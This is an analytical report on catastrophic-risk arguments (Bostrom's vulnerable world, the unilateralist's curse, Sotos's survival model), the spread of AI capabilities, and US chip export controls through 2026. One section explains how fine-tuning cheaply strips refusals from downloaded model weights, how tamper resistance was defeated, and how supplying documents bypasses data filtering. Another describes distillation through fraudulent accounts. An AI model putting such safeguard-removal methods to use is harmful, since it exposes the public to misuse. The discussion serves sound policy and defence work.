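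The remaining remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following existing law, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. If five people vote on the act worth −1, a majority wrongly approves it about 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, could agree on guidelines.

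All of this requires the people concerned to cooperate. If four of the five defer to the group and the fifth does not, the harmful act still goes ahead 16% of the time, and the decision is left to the one who ignores the others. The microbiologists belonged to a small profession, knew each other and depended on the same funders, but a government can't count on thousands of strangers to cooperate.

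Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it, and much of what people now call progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were perhaps too obedient, so the curse offset that fault. They give no evidence for either answer. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses their concession about progress against them. The principle is most persuasive where a mistake would be both irreversible and enormous, as with a recipe for a contagious weapon, and much less persuasive for ordinary dissent.

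### Sotos's model of survival

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applied the arithmetic of many holders to the survival of civilization. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, suggested that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations because they may destroy themselves soon after biotechnology becomes common.

Suppose that E people, groups or states each have the means to end civilization, and that each has the same chance P of using it in any year. The chance of surviving y years is

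C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the median is about

0.7 / (E × P)

Doubling the number of holders therefore halves the expected time, unless each becomes half as dangerous.

To get a sense of E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He claimed only that these people formed a large pool of competence if someone discovered a way to end civilization. With 10,000 holders and a P of one in ten million, the median is about 700 years, and the risk reaches 1% within ten years. If the number of holders also grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years. If all 180,000 frequent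 authors had the means, the median would be just under 40 years even without growth.

The count of authors is rough, but Sotos had no data at all for P. It combines hatred, madness, greed and accidents in a single number that is the same for everyone. He correctly points out that letting P vary from person to person would not make civilization safer if the average stayed the same, because the risk depends on the sum of everyone's chances. But a list of authors is almost no help in estimating that sum, because a few dangerous people can add more to it than everyone else combined.

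Skill and intent may also be linked, though it isn't clear whether skilled people are more or less likely to intend harm. Years of supervised laboratory work could weed out some unstable people, but someone might also train in order to kill, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a respected specialist.

The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds and that the first one ends civilization. But Aum Shinrikyo tried repeatedly to spread disease and hurt nobody with it. A partial disaster would presumably lead governments to impose controls and pay for vaccines, and Sotos says he leaves such near misses out. He treats a better defence as a reduction in E, so the model can't show whether a government does more good by spending on defences or on keeping people from acquiring the weapon.

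His most extreme result is that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left. This assumes that they all stay vulnerable throughout. If one in a thousand found a complete defence early on, roughly one in a thousand would survive. A permanent defence, if one is possible, would therefore be worth far more than a small reduction in the yearly risk.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

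Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) centres on the possibility that no such defence exists. It begins in 1933, when Leó Szilárd first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, instead of enriched uranium or plutonium.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Leo Szilárd could not have persuaded other physicists to keep this quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but it could not have explained the ban in public, and the physicists it put out of work would have tried to guess the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Once the secret was out, the government would have had to control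 materials found in every house. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his optimistic scenario, governments respond with informers, house searches and executions for possession. In the other, states collapse into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

The thought experiment removes the chokepoint that made nuclear control possible and leaves everything else unchanged. It shows that the chokepoint came from physics, not policy. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

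Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false.

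He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People adopt a technology without knowing its danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups use a weapon that is easy to make | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
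| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |

Type 1 concerns proliferation to individuals. Whether a weapon belongs to this type depends on both how destructive it is and how easy it is to make. Most cities would probably survive if it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilization probably would not survive if the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions from one release.

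Bostrom finds milder remedies useful but incomplete. To gain time, he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, he thinks researchers should avoid work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium, and a few closely monitored firms should make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines.

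He expects less from efforts to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction. Halving that number would lower the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or a million to devastate civilization. If the number needed is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of one range. That lowers the risk by about 10% if the uncertainty spans three ranges, and by about 5% if it spans six.

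The remaining option is prevention, which would require a state to watch its people closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and officers review what it finds. Stronger global governance would be needed to deal with states that attacked others or refused to monitor their own people. Both would take years to build, and a black ball might come with only days of warning, so he argues that waiting for clear proof of danger could leave too little time. He discusses building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly switched off.

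### Surveillance, tyranny and the rarity of mass killers

Bostrom acknowledges that total surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let a majority crush unpopular ways of living, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The economist Bryan Caplan had similarly suggested in a 2008 essay, "The Totalitarian Threat", that world government would make tyranny more durable, because free countries abroad had helped to undermine earlier totalitarian regimes.

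Bostrom replies that a well-designed system could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it, and that building one in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He only sketches the safeguards, and governments have a long record of misusing secret police. The system's operators would themselves hold a dangerous capability from the first day, even if no black ball ever appeared. A country that adopted the system alone would lose as much liberty as if every country had adopted it, and would still be exposed to a disease that someone released abroad.

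Monitoring everyone would also be difficult in practice. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and that a monitoring system judges both plotters and innocent people correctly 99.9% of the time. It would flag nearly all the plotters, along with 8 million innocent people, a thousand for each plotter. Officers could clear most of the innocent people after a closer look, but the system would also miss about eight plotters. That might be tolerable if each could destroy a building, but not if each could start a pandemic that killed billions.

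The figure of 8,000 is one person in a million. Bostrom calls it plausible that no threat could deter a larger share of people than that, but he cites no measurement. Airline pilots are a rough comparison, since each regularly has the means to kill hundreds of people. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have found more than one such crash, but they are extremely rare among the world's several hundred thousand pilots. The comparison is limited because pilots go through medical checks that the general public doesn't, and a suicidal pilot wouldn't necessarily destroy a civilization.

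How much this rarity reduces the danger depends on the weapon. If one person in a billion would still attack, that would be eight people worldwide. Civilization would survive them if devastation required hundreds of separate attackers, as with nuclear bombs that were easy to make, but eight would be too many if one release were enough.

Hanson (2018) raises another objection in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. According to a summary of his reply, he doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. The evidence on biological weapons up to 2022 gives him some support, since the work stayed hard even as DNA became cheap. This evidence can't refute a claim about what some future technology might do, but it does bear on how much freedom a government should give up now. Most of the measures Bostrom would start with, such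 as background checks in certain laboratories, impose a small enough burden that they make sense whether or not his hypothesis is true.

### When more effort helps the defender

Surveillance looks less necessary if defenders can keep up with attackers. Strategists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defends the idea against critics who say it has no agreed definition and can't be measured. They compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

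In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the ratio of attack spending to the defence spending it can overcome changes when both sides spend more. Some definitions of the balance assume that the ratio stays fixed, so that if $3 million of attack overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million overcomes $2 million. This can be wrong, because a wall along half a border is nearly useless if the attacker can walk round it, while a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. Cost was a significant reason that France did not extend its Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, which was partly why Germany went round them in 1940.

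In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe conclude that in some conflicts, growing investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later the defender. The attacker can initially exploit gaps in a thin defence, but these gaps shrink as the defender invests enough to cover nearly everything. Their two main cases are ground invasions and cyberattacks that use software flaws the defender has not found.

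A simplified version of the software case shows the pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance q of finding any one of them. The defender patches every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and the defender has not. The probability of this is q × (1 − q) for each flaw.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
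|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits until each finds half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that. But an attacker may need only one way in, and the last column improves only when the defender has found almost every flaw. A country that goes from finding 10% of flaws to finding 90% spends a great deal but is hardly any safer from a capable attacker.

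The number of attackers matters in the same uneven way. Suppose ten attackers search independently and share what they find. At 1%, together they have about nine usable flaws, compared with one for a lone attacker. At 99%, a lone attacker already knows nearly all the flaws the defender missed, so the other nine add almost nothing. If defenders could reach 99%, proliferation would matter little for this kind of attack.

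The example assumes that every user installs a patch at once, but millions of computers stayed vulnerable to EternalBlue long after Microsoft fixed the flaw. Programmers also add new flaws with each version, so the defender has to keep searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected AI to increase the number of flaws that both sides can find, which could move software through the dangerous middle of the table before it reaches the safer end.

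They think defence against swarms of drones might follow this course, but missile defence probably would not. Biology has no obvious equivalent of patching the last flaw, because people can't quickly update their immune systems. A larger advantage for the attacker is not always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm, and finds that they fare worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because the states then pay for large arsenals and any war is still large. That result depends on each side being able to deter the other, so it hardly applies to private attackers.

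### When publication helps the defender

What researchers publish can also affect whether defenders or attackers gain more. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and withheld the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics said that attackers would build their own and that defenders needed to study the model. Two master's students at Brown University made and published a copy to show that withholding it was futile. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

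In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe noted that both sides had borrowed their language from computer security, where researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the software maker time to fix it. They asked whether the reasons for that practice apply in other fields.

Publication adds to the danger only if attackers would not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and are able to use it. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. A top intelligence agency may be above the zone and an untrained person below it. Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a remedy exists, and they can get the remedy to everyone who needs it.

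The case for publishing is strongest for software flaws, because attackers could often find the flaw on their own, the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and the internet delivers it. The case is weaker for door locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. The case is weakest for uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

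For biology, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began as their paper appeared, shows that even a successful vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software patch. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December. By then countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths, and most of the world still had to wait for doses. Publishing the sequence was clearly right, because the virus was already spreading and defenders needed it. The balance is different for a virus that exists only in a laboratory, because publication could create the threat that a vaccine would be needed to counter.

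Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to resemble software less than AI researchers assumed. In one early fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can test their output against a public detector and keep whatever gets through. Grover's developers, who built the program to write fake news so that others could learn to spot it, found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect.

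They therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm, and they had few actual cases of misuse to draw on. They argued that even if somebody else will soon publish the same work, researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is sensible if the field can agree on a rule, but the two students at Brown had not agreed to one.

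The framework also separates the parts of an AI publication, because each helps different people. A new scientific idea is most useful to experts who nearly had it already. Working code helps people with less skill. Trained weights are especially useful to people who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

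## How AI capabilities reach more developers and users, 2020 to 2026

Anyone who can't get an existing model's weights has to train a model, and training keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, used figures like these to work out who gains from falling costs, and in what order.

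### The access effect and the performance effect

Their model has two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training, and the price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations (single calculations) the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, then determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Performance p is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, manufacturers make chips that do more per dollar, and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations. These improvements lower the cost of a fixed level of performance (the access effect) and raise the performance that a fixed budget buys (the performance effect).

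If three AI developers can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000, the richest will be the first to reach the performance level at which a dangerous capability appears. After further improvements the second will reach it too, and eventually the third, but by then the richest will have a far better model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will appear first at a few large companies. A government can start by supervising those companies, but it has limited time to prepare before others catch up.

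This order has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. That is thousands of times fewer than OpenAI's text model GPT-3 took, so a small laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous biology tool. A large company may also release a model before it has discovered everything the model can do.

The leaders' advantage also helps less against weapons than in business. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and a better model elsewhere helps only if someone uses it for defence. Such defence can work for software, where the stronger model may find the flaws first. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always works in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

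### Estimates of how fast training gets cheaper

Suppose a developer first reaches a capability with 5 × 10^26 operations. That is the speculative estimate that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years it is

5 × 10^26 / a^t

The last column of the table uses an illustrative cost of $500 million for the first training run and assumes that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the long-run average in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

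| Yearly fall in the operations needed | Operations needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.3 × 10^25 | $19 million |
| 3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | $5.5 million |
| 6-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 | $690,000 |
| 20-fold | 6.3 × 10^22 | $19,000 |

If the cost of the capability falls 3-fold each year, a developer with $1 million would have to wait about four years for it. The wait is under three years if the cost falls 6-fold each year, and under two if it falls 20-fold. The rate therefore largely determines whether a government has to deal with a few dozen developers or many thousands. Researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

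Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score C for each model. They assumed that C depends on the training compute F as

C = k × log F + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family shared a training method and differed in size. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about 6. But one family alone gave about 4 and another about 20, and with statistical error the range ran from 1 to 50.

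The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, published a higher estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models that set a record for reaching a given capability level with the least compute. For each level, the author drew a line through the records from 2023 to 2025. On a weighted average of the lines, the compute needed fell 60-fold per year; on the median line, it fell 16-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

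Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold. An Epoch AI newsletter cites published figures from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and its author estimates 10-fold, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

Some of the disagreement comes from limited data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and each trend line may rest on a handful of models. Developers also tune models to do well on well-known tests, which makes later models look more efficient than they are. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well with about an eleventh of the compute. This pair alone would imply that the compute needed for a given score falls more than 100-fold a year, which is hard to attribute to training methods.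 Better data, including data written by stronger models, probably explains a good part of such gains.

The averages may also overstate how much small developers gain. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 with 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 with 3 × 10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an analysis that traced a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 almost entirely to changes of this kind, whose benefit grows with scale. Only a 2.6-fold gain was the same at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers the less comforting explanation that researchers found methods suited to large computing budgets because they had large budgets. If so, people with small budgets might find efficient methods of their own.

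*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the best models' training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Controlling compute is therefore a fairly good way for a government to stop a rival from taking the lead, but a poor way to keep a capability scarce once the leaders have had it for a few years.

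### The price of a finished task

People who use someone else's model usually pay by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Token prices have fallen fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of reaching a fixed score on certain tests fell roughly 4-fold a year, about 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware and about 3-fold from better algorithms.

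The price of a token can be a poor guide to the cost of getting something done. Since late 2024 many models have worked through a problem at length before answering, and the user pays for all of that text. When OpenAI tested an early version of its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in December 2024, it used 172 times as much compute to raise the score from 76% to 88%. Failed attempts cost money too. The expected cost of one success is

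(price per token × tokens per attempt) / chance of success

Suppose a strong model costs $10 per million tokens, uses a million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $20 on average. A weak model at a tenth of the price costs $60 per success if it uses three million tokens per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty. The user also has to recognise a success, which is much harder with advice about a laboratory experiment than with a program that either runs or crashes.

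### Ways to get a model without training it from scratch

Few users train AI models, and a developer that trains its own can still borrow capabilities from a rival's. The ways these capabilities spread differ most in whether anyone can reverse the spread.

| Route | Who gains | What they get | How soon | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Companies and states with enough compute | A model they fully control | Often years after the first developer | Hardly, because the methods stay known |
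| Rented access | Anyone with an account | The model's answers, under the developer's rules | On release | Yes, apart from answers already given |
| Released weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The whole model | Months after the closed frontier, on average | No |
| Distillation | Rival developers | Part of the model's ability | Weeks or months after release | The developer can close accounts, but the copy remains |
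| Theft | Capable states, insiders | The whole model, possibly before release | At once | No |

Model weights are easy to move. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Barnett also notes that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Export rules for chips can therefore limit training much more than use.

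Sharing a model's weights with a small group is only slightly safer than publishing them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Barnett of MIRI thinks authorities might be able to stop a leak among a small group, but he sees no good way to verify that nobody kept a copy. The same problem would affect a treaty, because training leaves copies of a model on many chips. A government that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival.

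### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the lag as the time since the last date on which no closed model was significantly better.

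The scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled data. They used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its May 2026 estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 put the lag at three months, so there is no sign that open models are catching up. In late November 2026 the May figure was still the latest general estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, although the organisation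 had since measured a longer lag on hacking tasks.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar lag for one model on another index. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 while the best closed model scored 60. Because the frontier moves so fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

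The four-month lag is also an average for people who can run a very large model. Someone with a single consumer graphics card waits longer, though only up to a year, according to Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate. Defenders can start preparing once they learn what the closed model can do, so if a company gives software makers access two months before release, they have about six months instead of four.

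### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", which lets the student skip much of the expensive trial and error that went into the teacher. In an early example described by Epoch AI, the student DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT's makers had the teacher's weights. A rival who can only rent access to a teacher doesn't have its weights, but can still collect its answers and worked solutions.

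Chinese companies have a strong reason to do this. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. In 2025, when DeepSeek faced a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models, it said it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages, some of which happened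 to contain text written by OpenAI's models. Critics of Anthropic noted that it had itself agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't check its records. Even if the numbers are right, they don't show how much the models trained on these exchanges improved. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a small amount of well-chosen text can matter a lot late in training, when a developer teaches a model to solve problems step by step. Similarly, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, credits Chinese laboratories with strong researchers and substantial compute of their own, and thinks distillation mainly shortens the last, expensive stage of getting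 from a good model to one near the frontier.

Developers can slow distillation by checking customers' identities, watching for unusual patterns of questions and hiding the model's reasoning. These measures may fail because each question may look like one an honest customer would ask. The dependable protection is to withhold the model from customers, but this means giving up the income from it. If the student model's developer publishes its weights, anyone can keep and use for free a capability that was previously rented, without the teacher model's filters.

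### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the complete model, and may get it before the developer has released it or finished testing it. The RAND study that ranked attackers by their resources also defined five matching levels of security for weights. In 2024 RAND judged that companies could not yet reach level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, and thought they would need help from national security agencies to do so.

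It mostly advised companies to reduce exposure by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for disloyal employees as well as hackers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A cap of one megabit per second would lengthen the theft of a terabyte from hours to about three months, giving the company time to notice. Compression weakens this defence because a thief may accept a smaller, slightly degraded copy. Brown and colleagues, whom Barnett cites, argued in 2026 that aggressive compression makes weight theft practical.

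AI models can leak without being hacked. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. It is hard to persuade a company racing its competitors to guard against such leaks, because the precautions slow down its own researchers while much of the benefit goes to the public.

### Why safeguards on downloaded weights come off

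A company that rents out a model usually protects it by running separate filters on questions and answers and by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters. The refusals are stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so that person can also remove them with a little more training. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

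Tamper resistance is the attempt to make a model's safeguards survive retraining by people who want to remove them. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated attacks of this kind, and reported that its safeguards withstood far more retraining than those built with earlier methods. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then found that modest changes to the attack could defeat this protection. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to anticipate every later method of retraining, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

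Filtering the training data has worked better, because it leaves less in the model to recover. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small language models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text like that removed, a more than tenfold improvement on earlier safeguards. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it with the question, so a user can get around part of the protection by giving the model the right documents or a search tool that finds them. Larger models may also infer some of what the filter removed.

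A developer can also measure how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, and the company went ahead with the release. This test is a better basis for a release decision than checking whether the model's refusals hold, although it covers only the retraining methods known at the time.

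Filtering training data suits narrow knowledge that few honest users need, such as how to handle a particular pathogen. It suits hacking much less well, because a model learns to find flaws in software largely by learning to read and write software, and a developer that removed that material would have little to sell to programmers.

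## Controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

No government can recall published weights or stop researchers from learning a better training method. Chips are easier to control, because a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and a developer needs tens of thousands of them to train a leading model.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train AI models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures and packages most of Nvidia's chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

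ASML doesn't sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have also tightened their rules on other chipmaking equipment (Bank of Finland, *BOFIT Weekly Review 34/2026*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that these controls have held SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at a manufacturing process that TSMC was already using in 2018.

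The finished clusters are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest cluster in 2030 would hold two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

Chips are much harder to track between the factory and the data centre. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that smugglers send servers through third countries as ordinary freight, so a server's size does not rule out smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack.

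### The American rules, from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

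In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip that had a processing-performance score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It wanted to keep China from using American technology for supercomputers and military AI. The data-exchange condition singled out chips suited to large clusters, but Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips below that speed and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

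BIS removed that condition a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule covered data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more, and some that scored as little as 1,600 if they had enough performance for their size. It also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored just under 2,400. It was slow at training models but good at running them, because its memory was faster than the H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, about a million Nvidia chips, most of them designed to stay under the thresholds, reached China legally in 2024, compared with some 200,000 of Huawei's main AI chip. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

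The Biden administration's last rule, known as the diffusion rule, was issued in January 2025 and covered the whole world. Officials feared that chips would reach China through other countries and wanted to influence where the largest clusters were built. Close allies were largely exempt. Most other countries had a basic ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. It did not cover published weights.

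After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. The administration had no replacement ready, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares the withdrawal to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. Chinese companies, which could not buy the best chips, could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

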